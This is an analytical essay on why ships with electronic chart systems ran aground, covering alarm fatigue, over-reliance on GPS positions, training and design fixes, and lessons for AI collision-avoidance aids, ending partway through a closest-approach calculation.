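A strict captain might give a simpler explanation, that these officers are careless, because the rules require an audible alarm and a professional officer investigates every one. Some evidence supports this view. MAIB (2023) complained in a safety flyer that crews often did without two other safeguards, the dedicated lookout at night and the bridge watch alarm, although international rules require both. A lookout does not produce hundreds of false alarms, so alarm fatigue cannot explain why a crew would sail without one. It also cannot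 explain the loud music on the *CSL Thames*.

Indiscipline alone probably doesn't explain why crews silence alarms. Third officers were the most likely to report that crews silenced alarms without investigating, but 44 percent of masters, who are responsible for discipline on board, said the same. The cruise ship captain who wrote about electrical tape was responsible for more than 6,000 passengers and had already raised the problem with the manufacturer. Condor's masters had asked their company's permission before they turned off the sound.

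People ashore reacted to poor alarms in much the same way. Schliemann-Haug adapted a questionnaire that Bransby and Jenkinson had used in the 1990s with 96 control-room operators at 15 chemical plants and power stations. On several questions, the seafarers' answers closely resembled those of the operators, who worked before good alarm management was common in their industries. The resemblance suggests that poor alarms, rather than a lack of discipline, explain how both groups reacted.

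Those industries now have a benchmark that one operator can be expected to handle at most about 12 alarms an hour. Schliemann-Haug's two ships averaged 18.3 an hour in coastal waters and 27.9 near port. If two officers share the alarms, the coastal load is within the benchmark, but the load near port is still above it. Schliemann-Haug suspected that the benchmark is too high for a ship's bridge, because officers must steer and avoid traffic while dealing with alarms, whereas much of a plant's machinery regulates itself.

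The most direct way to find out how much of this behaviour better alarms would eliminate is to remove most of the useless alarms and see whether officers start responding to the rest. The quieter of the two sister ships would have been a good place to try this, but the comparison counted alarms and did not measure how well officers responded. Without such a test, nobody can say how large the effect would be.

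Poor alarms are a convincing explanation on the *Umm Salal* and Condor's ferries, where crews acted to stop a constant nuisance. They explain less on the *Ovit*, whose officers knew the alarm's sound did not work and never reported the fault, and least on the *CSL Thames*, where nobody seems to have wondered about the lack of sound.

AMSA's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin Issue 14* says that officers need to set alarms to avoid overload, but that they must understand an alarm before they disable it. By that standard, an officer alone at night needs to know that the sound is off and to look at the chart often enough to make up for it.

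## Was the cause over-reliance, poor training or poor design?

All three contributed, in proportions that differ from ship to ship. Over-reliance describes what an officer did, while poor training and poor design are possible reasons he did it. A finding of over-reliance therefore does not explain why the officer trusted the screen or what would have changed his mind.

Over-reliance is a poor description of what happened on the *Muros* and the *CSL Thames*, because their equipment gave correct warnings that nobody acted on. A fair test of that explanation requires accidents in which the equipment was wrong. The best documented of these is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995, years before ECDIS became compulsory.

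### The terms

Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). It uses "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, and it names false alarms as a common cause of disuse. It uses "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who must work with the result.

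*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two forms of over-reliance. Automation complacency occurs when people check the automation too little and miss its faults. Automation bias occurs when they give its output too much weight against other evidence, so they may overlook a problem it did not flag or follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and novices showed these effects. Simple practice did not stop complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent bias.

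These findings apply only partly to a ship's bridge. In the experiments, complacency appeared mainly when several tasks competed for a person's attention, whereas an officer on a quiet night watch may have too little to do. Explanations that use these terms can also be circular. If the only evidence that an officer was complacent is that he missed a fault, complacency does not explain why he missed it. The explanation needs separate evidence of what he knew, saw and discounted.

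### The Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 2225 the next day it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The officers thought the ship was about 17 miles farther east. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

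Within an hour or so of departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose from its connector. It ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate made no allowance for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. Over the 33 hours to the grounding, the average drift was:

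17 nautical miles ÷ 33 hours = about 0.5 knots.

The NTSB calculated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for about 10.6 of the 17 miles. The wind also pushed on the ship's high sides.

The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, and marked its data as invalid. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked.

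The autopilot, made by STN Atlas, did not read the "invalid" mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or a position that stopped changing. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check the mark. As a result, the autopilot steered by the estimated positions, and the map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

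Another alarm should have caught the error. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. At half a knot, the ship drifted that far about every 13 minutes. But both estimates now came from the same compass and speed log, so they still matched as the ship drifted away from the estimated position, and the alarm did not sound.

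The officers had some reason to trust this alarm, because earlier GPS faults had usually set it off and made the map jump about. They had come to depend on a backup alarm and no longer checked the receiver's own status display. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry.

### The cues they discounted

On the last evening, the officers had several chances to discover the error:

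| Time | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1845 to 1920 | A radar target appeared where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been. It was probably another buoy, about 15 miles from the real one. | The chief officer took it for the expected buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming this by eye. |
| About 2030 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then high red lights, from radio towers on Nantucket. | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. |
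| By 2145 | The second buoy did not appear. | The second officer twice told the master that he had seen it. |
| Soon after 2210 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing more. |

The chief officer's mistake is easier to excuse, because the wrong buoy appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. The second officer had more evidence that something was wrong. He testified that he reported seeing the missing buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and perhaps the radar had not picked it up. His explanation is strong evidence of automation bias, since other people had told him of the conflicting evidence. That bias does not excuse his false report, which deprived the master of a chance to investigate.

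The master supervised the watch closely. He telephoned or visited the bridge several times that evening, asked about both buoys and required hourly positions on the paper chart. But the officers took those positions from the GPS receiver, so the paper chart repeated the receiver's error instead of providing an independent check.

The ship also had Loran-C, an independent system that used radio stations on land. It gave the correct position when the master had it checked after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS at 1700 and 1800 and found the Loran-C position about a mile to the south-east. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which at a steady half knot would have put the ship about 14 miles west of its GPS position by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

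Disuse also occurred on the same bridge, where the depth alarm was set to zero, as the crew did in port to stop it sounding continuously. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it could have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding. He also had the only radar in use on its 6-mile range. After the ship unexpectedly veered at about 2220, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12 miles and saw Nantucket. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

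The NTSB named over-reliance, inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's inaction together as the probable cause. Lack of knowledge is the weakest explanation for the missed status display, because the officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant. But they had learned the system on the job, mostly while it was working normally, and had little practice in recognising a fault. Poor design is a stronger explanation. A continuous alarm would have alerted them soon after they left Bermuda, when the ship was still in open ocean and close to its track.

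### The same failure in 2023

The *Marco Polo*, a 150-metre ferry, grounded twice off southern Sweden on 22 October 2023 after its ECDIS switched to dead reckoning. The report *MARCO POLO* (2025), by the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority (SHK), attributes the loss of position to a fault in a GPS receiver.

The fault occurred at 0200, during the change of watch. Alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems for ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged all of them. The outgoing second officer knew that the receiver had lost its signal and that the ship's other GPS receiver was working. A switch at the chart table would have selected it. But the second officer assumed that his relief, the third officer, also understood the problem, and he left the bridge. When a seaman reported that one radar had no position, the third officer decided that the fault was limited to that radar.

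The ECDIS calculated that the ship was drifting two degrees to the right, when it was drifting two or three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees takes a ship 1.2 to 1.5 nautical miles off its track every hour. In fog, the ferry passed west of the island of Hanö, when it should have passed east, and struck a shoal at 0513.

The vibrations lasted about 20 seconds and brought the master to the bridge. The ECDIS showed the ship on its planned route, so he took over the navigation and ordered a heading towards the harbour approach. But the displayed position was wrong, and the heading took the ship onto another shoal, where it stuck at 0524. The ECDIS then showed the ship drifting in water 30 metres deep, and the master concluded that it had lost propulsion.

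An hour later the master telephoned the Swedish rescue centre. The operator could see the ship's AIS track and told him that he appeared to be aground. The master replied that his ECDIS showed deep water. He did not accept that its position was wrong until a second call, which began at 0649, after the operator had asked him to check a paper chart. This delayed the response to a major oil spill.

The crew dismissed correct alarms from the equipment, then over-relied on it by believing a wrong position. The master was not there for the alarms, so he had less warning than the third officer, but one radar did label its position "Dead Reckoned".

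The accident also shows the limits of a remedy the NTSB proposed after the *Royal Majesty* grounding, alarms that continue until somebody silences them. On the *Marco Polo*, alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes and the crew silenced them each time. The NTSB also proposed that bridge systems compare several position receivers and warn when they disagree. That would probably have helped more, because it would have shown the third officer that the ECDIS position was wrong, which he had not understood from the loss of signal.

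### Was the MSC Antonia misled by false signals?

Deliberate interference can also make a satellite position wrong. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. Spoofing can be more deceptive because the receiver may keep reporting a position as if nothing had happened.

The container ship *MSC Antonia* grounded near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that three ship-tracking companies considered interference a probable factor. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) quotes an executive at one of the three, Pole Star Global, who concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions.

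There is good evidence of interference, but much weaker evidence that it caused the grounding. According to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025), the *MSC Antonia*'s AIS position jumped about and was at one point about 80 kilometres inland. No officer would believe that position, whereas the false position on the *Royal Majesty* was dangerous because it was plausible. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know what the bridge displays showed, whether the crew noticed the jumps and how they were navigating afterwards, none of which can be learned from tracking data. Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* treated the jamming report as unverified.

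### Which accidents were which?

The groundings with the best evidence divide fairly clearly by whether the equipment was right about the danger:

| Ship | What the equipment had right | What it had wrong | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFL Performer*, 2008 | The bank was on the chart | Nothing important | Did not run the route check or set a guard zone |
| *CSL Thames*, 2011 | An alarm appeared seven minutes before the grounding | Nothing important | Did not look at the screen |
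| *Ovit*, 2013 | The route check listed the bank | The words "no alarms" were misleading | Did not properly check the route |
| *Commodore Clipper*, 2014 | The cross-track alarm was on for 11 minutes | The rock was 0.6 m shallower than charted | Did not respond to the alarm |
| *Muros*, 2016 | The route check listed the bank | The small-scale chart drew one contour in the wrong place | Closed the list unread |
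| *Royal Majesty*, 1995 | The receiver displayed "DR" | The position was 17 miles out | Believed the map |
| *Marco Polo*, 2023 | Alarms reported the lost signal | The position was on the wrong side of an island | Silenced the alarms and believed the ECDIS |

The crews in the first five accidents would have been safer if they had used the equipment more, while those in the last two would have been safer if they had trusted the position it showed less. A general instruction to rely less on ECDIS would have helped on the *Royal Majesty* and the *Marco Polo*, but it could have led the other crews to use the equipment even less.

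Investigators grouped most of the first five cases in the table together because of how the crews had used their ECDIS. A search for accidents caused by false positions would produce a different list, so the table does not show that disuse is the more common failure.

### Who blames over-reliance?

In the British and Danish investigators' joint study, DMAIB found that some masters, managers and deep-sea pilots complained of over-reliance, which they usually associated with officers not looking out of the window. One cruise ship master said his officers could spend all day looking at the screen.

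Researchers who watched officers at work, however, found that some sat beside the ECDIS almost continuously but did not look at it throughout the watch. They rarely looked at it in the Bay of Biscay and other open waters, because the picture hardly changed, and concentrated on it when more was happening. One second officer thought he looked out at least as much as he had with paper charts, since he no longer had to walk to the chart table. A third officer admitted that it was easy to become engrossed in the screen on a long approach to port.

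The presence of an observer may have encouraged officers to look outside. A more basic problem with the complaint is that screen time is a poor measure of reliance, because an officer can look out of the window all night and still give the map more weight than what they see. On the *Royal Majesty*, two lookouts reported what they saw, but the second officer gave their reports less weight than the map.

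DMAIB attributed over-reliance to the equipment's general reliability and doubted that criticising officers would reduce it. Only officers who had experienced chart errors or an unannounced loss of satellite positioning fully understood why they had to check the position by other means. This suggests that officers base their trust in the equipment on experience, which works well only when faults are common.

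### Was it a lack of training?

The IMO made a general ECDIS course compulsory but let shipowners and the countries where ships are registered decide whether officers also needed a course on the model their ship used. In his foreword to the *Ovit* report, MAIB's chief inspector, Steve Clinch, wrote that many owners were coming to see the second course as essential. The *Ovit*'s officers had taken both courses, but he called their knowledge "wholly inadequate".

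The joint study is good evidence that the *Ovit*'s officers were not unusual. DMAIB reports that most users could plot and load routes confidently but typically struggled to explain safety settings, alerts or sensor inaccuracies. Some officers who planned voyages did not know the difference between the safety contour and the safety depth. Officers tended to stop learning once they could manage the daily tasks.

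Few users had formal training in detecting and diagnosing a malfunction. Some ships held drills, but these were usually discussions around a table, because masters did not want to disconnect equipment such as the GPS. The crews of the *Royal Majesty* and the *Marco Polo* needed practice in detecting malfunctions. SHK named deficient training as an underlying cause on the *Marco Polo*, behind inadequate procedures and the crew's dependence on a single method of navigation.

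The users with expert knowledge had received extensive training from their companies, mainly cruise and tanker operators. This is some evidence that better training works, though these companies also had more elaborate procedures, and the cruise ships often had better-integrated bridges. Even planners who understood the safety settings seldom used them to full advantage, and the *Muros*'s second officer knew how to check a single leg of the route but did not.

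### From the officer to the equipment

Clinch's foreword already contained much of the argument for blaming design. He wrote that as long as people could operate ECDIS badly, some would, and that training and company culture could only partly compensate. He hoped the next generation of equipment would depend less on how well people performed.

Three years later, in its *Muros* report, MAIB turned from operators to design. It saw growing evidence that manufacturers had designed the first ECDIS sets chiefly to meet the IMO's performance standards, with too little attention to users. The joint study developed this criticism. DMAIB thought that designers had automated the warnings because they could, without fully testing the consequences in pilotage waters or with different crews and charts. Drawing a danger line or writing a note on the chart had also become harder than on paper. Officers responded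 by using as few functions as they could.

Design also explains better than carelessness why the same officers distrusted the alarms and trusted the position.

Some of the study's evidence fits this explanation less well. Most users were satisfied with their ECDIS, and very few reported difficulty switching between makes. DMAIB suggested that officers might seldom change systems or might adapt quickly when they do. However, satisfaction is weak evidence of safety, because an officer who has muted the alarms and never lost a GPS signal has little reason to be dissatisfied.

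The change of emphasis from blaming operators to blaming design was mainly British and Danish. The NTSB had already criticised the *Royal Majesty*'s equipment in detail in 1997, while SHK's statement of causes in 2025 concerned procedures, reliance and training.

### Fatigue, morale and supervision

Fatigue can make these errors more likely, but rested officers can make them too. It is a serious alternative explanation for the grounding of the *Muros*, whose second officer may have dozed during an uneventful night watch. The *Ovit* and the *Marco Polo* also grounded before dawn. But the *CSL Thames* and the *Commodore Clipper* grounded in daylight, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue on the *Royal Majesty*. Its second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous night watch and napped for two more before the watch in which the ship grounded.

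Low morale probably mattered less. MAIB reports that it affected the *Ovit*'s crew generally, and it may partly explain why the second officer did not supervise the planning. But it cannot explain the silent alarm, because the officers had tolerated that since before the crew change in Hamburg was cancelled.

The *Ovit*, the *Muros*, the *Royal Majesty* and the *Marco Polo* all ran aground even though the officer had a lookout who could have questioned a mistake. The *Ovit*'s cadet did not report the lights he saw. On the *Royal Majesty* and the *Marco Polo*, crew members spoke up, but the officer in charge dismissed or misunderstood them. A second person helps only if the officer treats a conflicting report as a reason to check.

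Weak supervision is the strongest candidate among these rival causes, because a proper check by the master would probably have prevented the groundings of the *CFL Performer*, the *Ovit* and the *Muros*, whatever the officers' training or the quality of the alarms. Supervision helped much less when the displayed position was wrong. The masters of the *Royal Majesty* and the *Marco Polo* both came to the bridge and checked the ship's position, but on displays that used the same wrong position.

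## Did training and new standards stop these accidents?

Training and new standards have not stopped these accidents. Ships with trained officers have continued to run onto charted dangers, and one, the *Kaami*, was a total loss in 2020. These measures may still have prevented other groundings, which would not appear in accident reports. The evidence is strongest for training, but it favours thorough company training over the required courses. The changes to alarms, menus and charts are expected to help, but there is still little evidence that they do.

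### The Kaami

The general cargo ship *Kaami* was sailing from Drogheda, Ireland, to Slite, Sweden, with a cargo of fuel made from waste. At 0141 on 23 March 2020 it struck Sgeir Graidach, a charted shoal in the Little Minch, a strait in the Hebrides. A helicopter had lifted all eight crew to safety by 0421, but the rocks eventually opened every tank forward of the engine room.

MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) traces the accident to a plan that only one person had seen. The ship had two navigators, the master and the chief officer. Company procedures required the chief officer to plan each voyage and the master to approve it. But cargo work kept the chief officer busy in port, so the master had planned every voyage since both joined the ship a month earlier. The chief officer knew that a second person should check the plan, but he did not think it was his place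 to check the master's work.

The IMO recommends a route through the strait for northbound ships. The master relied on his experience of the area and chose a different one. The chart cell covering the recommended route was not loaded on the ECDIS.

The *Kaami*'s chief officer took over the watch just before 2300, after about three hours' sleep. At 0135, a watchkeeper on the fishing vessel *Ocean Harvest* warned him by radio that he was heading into "shoal waters". The *Kaami* was making 10.6 knots and was about a nautical mile from where it grounded. The chief officer thanked the watchkeeper and said he would alter course in a few minutes. He thought the warning referred to the Shiant Islands, some 7 nautical miles ahead. He then made the next planned turn, 10 degrees to the right, and the ship struck the shoal.

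MAIB found these settings on the ECDIS:

| Setting | On the *Kaami* | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour | 5 m | Shallower than the ship's draught of 5.4 m |
| Guard zone | 3 minutes, but switched off | No advance warning |
| Alarm volume | Zero | Every alarm was silent |
| Automatic route check during planning | Off | The master had to start the check himself |
| Chart information | Everything switched on | Clutter could hide isolated dangers on a zoomed-out chart |

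If the guard zone had been on, the contour alarm would have started three minutes before the ship crossed the contour. At 10.6 knots, the ship would then have been about half a nautical mile away, or eleven ship lengths, which was probably enough room to turn. The chief officer had already misunderstood a warning given twice as early, so he might have dismissed the alarm too. But the ECDIS could also highlight a hazard on the chart, and he could hardly have mistaken a highlighted shoal just ahead for islands 7 miles away.

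The route check MAIB ran listed 479 errors for the whole voyage, but only 15 for the leg on which the ship grounded. Those 15 included two isolated dangers and a crossing of the safety contour.

### Why had the courses not helped?

Both officers had taken the general ECDIS course and had recently completed training on their own model, the JRC JAN 2000. The second course was computer-based, with a video link to the company that had installed the equipment, and they passed an online assessment. MAIB concluded that neither could use the ECDIS safely and effectively.

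Part of MAIB's reasoning is weak. It treated the master's failure to run the route check as a sign that he did not understand the system. But the second officer of the *Muros* understood the same function and still ignored its results. MAIB also could not tell from the *Kaami*'s ECDIS whether anyone had run the check.

The ECDIS settings are better evidence. For a month, the officers left the safety contour set to a depth too shallow for their ship to float in. The master thought the screen showed too much information, but even after both courses he was not confident enough to change the display. He had little recent practice because a second officer had planned the voyages on his previous ship and he had only checked them.

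Paperwork can also give a false picture of what officers know. Officers on the *Kea Trader*, which was lost in 2017, had completed forms confirming that they were familiar with the bridge equipment, but according to AMSA's *Navigation Safety* (2021), none of the watchkeepers knew the actual safety settings on the ECDIS.

Assessments by the insurer NorthStandard since early 2024 suggest that gaps in ECDIS knowledge are common. Splash247's *ECDIS knowledge gaps laid bare in first industry-wide benchmark* reports that two-thirds of bridge teams could not identify chart updates. Infomarine adds that many were confused about safety contours. Without results from the same test in earlier years, these figures cannot show whether officers' knowledge has improved.

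The best evidence for training comes from the British and Danish investigators' joint study, in which the expert users had received extensive training from their companies. This finding supports practice on the ship's own equipment, with someone competent to correct mistakes, but gives little support to another short course ending in a test.

An independent check would have addressed the problem on the *Kaami* more directly. The company has since introduced a voyage plan form that requires two checks, and it can ask any ship for images of its ECDIS. The company's auditor had inspected the *Kaami* a month before the accident and found nothing wrong with its voyage planning or ECDIS use. However, he had no ECDIS training and had never served on a ship that used ECDIS as its primary means of navigation.

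A second check also requires a second navigator with time to make it. In 2004 MAIB proposed that most merchant ships over 500 gross tonnage carry at least two watchkeeping officers besides the master. In 2014 it made a similar proposal for ships on short sea routes. Neither proposal gained enough support from other countries at the IMO.

### Fewer objects that set off alarms

Some excess alarms came from the rules for displaying charts, which the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) sets in its S-52 standard. Under the previous edition of the S-52 presentation library, which governs symbols and alerts, rocks, wrecks and obstructions could set off the same audible alarm as the safety contour, although the IMO's standard required only a visible indication for them. Edition 4.0 corrected this. IHO (2019) explains that it also gave each type of charted object a defined alert priority,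 so that different makes of ECDIS would respond in the same way.

This should reduce the number of alarms without hiding the dangers, but a real rock may now produce only a silent message.

The new edition took several years to reach ships. The IHO began its review in 2012, after investigations found that some sets did not display charts or raise alarms correctly. The IHO's *New normative references for the type approval of ECDIS* (2015) gave owners until 31 July 2016 to change over. The deadline then moved to 31 August 2017, according to the Nautical Institute's *UKHO urges ship owners to upgrade to new digital chart standards* (2016).

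The chairman of the IHO group responsible for S-52 predicted that fewer audible alarms would be one of the update's biggest benefits. Within a year of the deadline, however, alerts were still the most common annoyance among users in the joint study, so the update did not solve the problem. It may have reduced it, but the study did not compare updated sets with old ones.

Another remedy, bridge alert management, is meant for faults that set off alarms on several displays at once. In 2010 the IMO adopted a standard that sorts alerts into emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions, and brings them together so officers can see which are most urgent.

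The two sister ships on which Schliemann-Haug counted alarms both met this standard, yet one had more than three times as many alarms as the other, so meeting the standard does not guarantee few alarms. A fair test would compare similar ships with and without the standard, on the same route and with the same settings.

### Common names and menus

Over 30 companies made ECDIS, so officers also had to learn different names and menus for the same functions. In 2019 the IMO issued guidelines (MSC.1/Circ.1609) that set common terms, icons and groupings of information for navigation equipment. These should help officers find a function on an unfamiliar system.

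It is unclear how many accidents this would prevent. Very few users in the joint study reported difficulty switching between makes, and common names do not correct differences in how the software works, such as the link between two depth settings that could disable the contour alarm on the *Muros*.

### Charts with denser depth data

Training cannot fix the wide spacing of depth contours, but the IHO's new S-100 family of standards can. Within it, S-102 supplies a dense grid of depths and S-104 supplies water levels. An ECDIS using the grid could draw a boundary close to the depth the officer chose. In the Little Russel, where the *Commodore Clipper* grounded, it could have drawn one near 6.3 metres instead of moving to the 10-metre contour. Water-level data could then have adjusted the boundary as the tide changed. Admiralty expects more detailed depth data to reduce unnecessary contour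 crossings and grounding alarms.

Even with denser chart data, the officer would still need to choose the right depth for the safety contour. On both the *Commodore Clipper* and the *Kaami* it was set to 5 metres, which was unsafe, and denser data would only have let the ECDIS draw that contour more accurately.

Some early evidence comes from New Zealand, where the hydrographic authority tested the new data in the Tory Channel, which has strong currents. IHO's *The S-100 framework is now operational* (2026) reports that scores for understanding the charted surroundings in an emergency were 19 percent higher than with existing charts, and scores for decision support were 58 percent higher. The testers used questionnaires, surveys and observation, so the scores partly reflect users' opinions, and they do not measure groundings.

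According to the same article, some users worry about too much information, but the IHO expects them to learn which layers to switch off. The *Kaami*'s master had not learned to do this with the simpler charts he already had.

Most large ships cannot yet use the new S-100 charts as their official ones. IHO's *Standards in Force* shows that the specifications for charts, depth grids and water levels took effect on 1 January 2026. The current edition of the specification for combining them on an ECDIS followed on 12 November. Finland announced that it would release its first S-100 charts and depth data in September, according to Moottori's *Ensimmäiset uusien standardien mukaiset digitaaliset navigointituotteet julkaistaan* (2026). But in March 2026 no approved S-100 ECDIS was on sale, and the industry expected the first around 2028, according to The Maritime Executive's *How the Industry is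 Building S-100 Readiness*.

New ECDIS installations must support S-100 from 1 January 2029. The UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO, 2025) says owners will not have to replace existing sets, so many ships will probably keep the old contours well into the 2030s.

### Later groundings

Some later accidents had causes that none of these remedies addresses. The cargo ship *BBC Marmara* ran aground in the Little Minch on 25 July 2021, sixteen months after the *Kaami*. Its watchkeeper had been drinking and fell asleep. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) found that the crew used neither a lookout nor the watch alarm, so nothing on the bridge could wake him.

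The coastguard did not prevent the accident either. After the *Kaami* grounding, it had reviewed its monitoring system and added alert zones around hazards. But another task distracted the operator on duty, who had no training in managing distractions.

The *BBC Marmara* was not unusual in lacking these safeguards. In November 2023, MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* counted 81 completed investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since the watch alarm became compulsory in 2009. In 20 of them, about a quarter, an officer was alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, the watch alarm was off, or both. Some crews regarded the alarm as a nuisance, and its key or code was often kept on the bridge. Crews could easily switch off a new ECDIS alarm too.

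The chemical tanker *Chem Alya* grounded on the Shingles Bank, off the south coast of England, on 25 October 2021 while leaving through the Needles Channel. The IMO advises laden tankers of over 10,000 gross tonnage not to use the channel, and this warning was also on the chart. The *Chem Alya* had a gross tonnage of 11,939. MAIB's *Grounding of chemical tanker Chem Alya* (2022), a short preliminary assessment, found that the bridge team had not worked together effectively or made full use of the ECDIS.

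The tanker's managers have since banned their ships from the channel. Like the tide restriction that Condor introduced after the *Commodore Clipper* grounded, this ban protects a ship even if its officers misread the ECDIS, as long as they obey the ban.

Better depth data would not have prevented the *Marco Polo*'s grounding in 2023 either, because its ECDIS had the wrong position and would have shown accurate depths for the wrong place. Australian investigators have published only preliminary findings on the *Coral Adventurer*'s grounding in December 2025, so it is too early to draw lessons from it.

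Port inspections cover more ships than accident investigations do. AMSA reports that 23 of the 502 ships Australia detained from 2018 to 2020, or about 5 percent, had ECDIS deficiencies. All 23 cases involved officers who were unfamiliar with how to operate it. So the problem was still serious enough to hold ships in port after the ECDIS requirement had fully taken effect. But the number of detentions is also hard to interpret, because it depends partly on which ships inspectors choose and how closely they question the officers.

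### Has ECDIS reduced groundings overall?

ECDIS has probably prevented some groundings, but the best-known figures are predictions. Before the IMO made ECDIS compulsory, four northern European countries commissioned a safety assessment from the classification society Det Norske Veritas. Fjæreide, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Formal Safety Assessment of Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS)* that ECDIS would prevent about 36 percent of groundings among ships already on a dangerous course.

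The study used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. For example, the chance that an officer notices a danger might depend on how much time he has to look for it. Some of the probabilities came from statistics and others from experts' judgement. In the model, ECDIS reduced groundings mainly because it gave officers more time, a better overview and more up-to-date charts.

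The officers' answers in the joint study support part of this reasoning. Seatrade Maritime's *ECDIS still in ‘implementation phase’ after two decades* reports that the main benefit the officers mentioned was saving time by not plotting positions by hand. The model did not depend mainly on alarms, so widespread silencing of alarms does not by itself refute the prediction.

Two other assumptions look more doubtful. One was that trained, qualified officers would be using the ECDIS, but in several later accidents formally qualified officers could not use it well. The model also covered only what happens once a ship is on a dangerous course, so it left out any increase in dangerous courses caused by ECDIS itself. On the *Muros*, for example, an officer used a mouse to drag the route onto a sandbank.

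The assessment also assumed complete chart coverage. *ECDIS and ENC Coverage*, a follow-up by Vanem, Eide and colleagues (2008), used the actual coverage on eleven routes and predicted reductions of 19 to 38 percent. It also described a 2007 Russian simulator study in which trained navigators brought a ship into Helsinki with and without ECDIS. With ECDIS, most had a lower pulse and there were fewer near-groundings. This is more direct evidence than the model, but it is weak evidence of how a tired officer would perform after months of sailing with the alarms off.

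These predictions are difficult to check against accident records. Vanem and colleagues expected ECDIS to prevent an average of 0.011 groundings per ship per year, or one a year for every 91 ships. That is higher than the total rate in the database they used, which recorded no more than about 0.007 groundings of any kind per ship per year between 1980 and 2005. One reason for the mismatch is that the model included minor groundings that nobody reports, so even a large reduction might be hard to see in the records.

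A list of ECDIS accidents cannot answer the question either, because it gets longer as more ships carry the equipment. Suppose that 1,000 ships each ground once in 100 years without ECDIS, and that ECDIS prevents 36 percent of those groundings:

| Ships with ECDIS | Groundings a year on ships with ECDIS | Groundings a year on other ships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 9.00 | 9.64 |
| 500 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 8.20 |
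| 1,000 | 6.40 | 0 | 6.40 |

In this invented fleet, groundings on ships with ECDIS increase tenfold while total groundings fall by a third. An investigator who looked only at the ships with ECDIS would think the problem was growing.

Comparing all groundings before and after 2012 would avoid that mistake, but traffic and reporting also changed, and the watch alarm became compulsory shortly before ECDIS did. A fall in groundings could be due to any of these changes.

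A better comparison would use the staggered deadlines for fitting ECDIS. If ECDIS prevents groundings, the grounding rate should have fallen first among the ships that had to fit it first. Even this would need records of when each ship began using ECDIS, because some, like the *Ovit*, had it before the rules required it.

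## Which lessons apply to AI collision-avoidance aids?

Most lessons from the ECDIS groundings also apply to AI collision-avoidance aids, and silent failure becomes a bigger problem. But having a second person check the plan, which would probably have prevented several of the groundings, has no real equivalent. Nobody can check a collision-avoidance manoeuvre before the ship leaves port, because the other vessel hasn't appeared yet. Once it does, the officer may have only minutes to judge the aid's advice.

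### How the aid works

A collision-avoidance aid first finds other vessels with radar, AIS and cameras. Cameras can pick up small boats that carry no AIS and reflect radar poorly. A machine-learning model trained on labelled pictures marks the objects in each camera image. The software then works out which detections belong to the same vessel and links them over time into a track, which gives the vessel's course and speed.

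The aid uses the tracks to calculate how close each vessel will pass. It alerts the officer if a vessel will pass too close, and some systems also recommend a manoeuvre. Maritime Professional's *Tech Talk* lists similar steps for a system made by Anschütz: target detection, situation analysis, risk visualisation, trajectory calculation and confirmation. The company tested it on more than 250 collision scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord and said that every function had performed excellently. A buyer would also need to know how many vessels the system missed and how many false alerts it gave.

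The alert depends on two figures that ordinary radar sets have calculated for decades. The closest point of approach (CPA) is how near the other vessel will pass if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to own ship and **v** is its velocity relative to own ship, then:

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

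Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, is heading west at 9 knots. Writing each pair as (east, north):

**r** = (3, 4)

**v** = (−9, 0) − (0, 12) = (−9, −12)

TCPA = (27 + 48) ÷ (81 + 144) = 75 ÷ 225 = 1/3 hour, or 20 minutes

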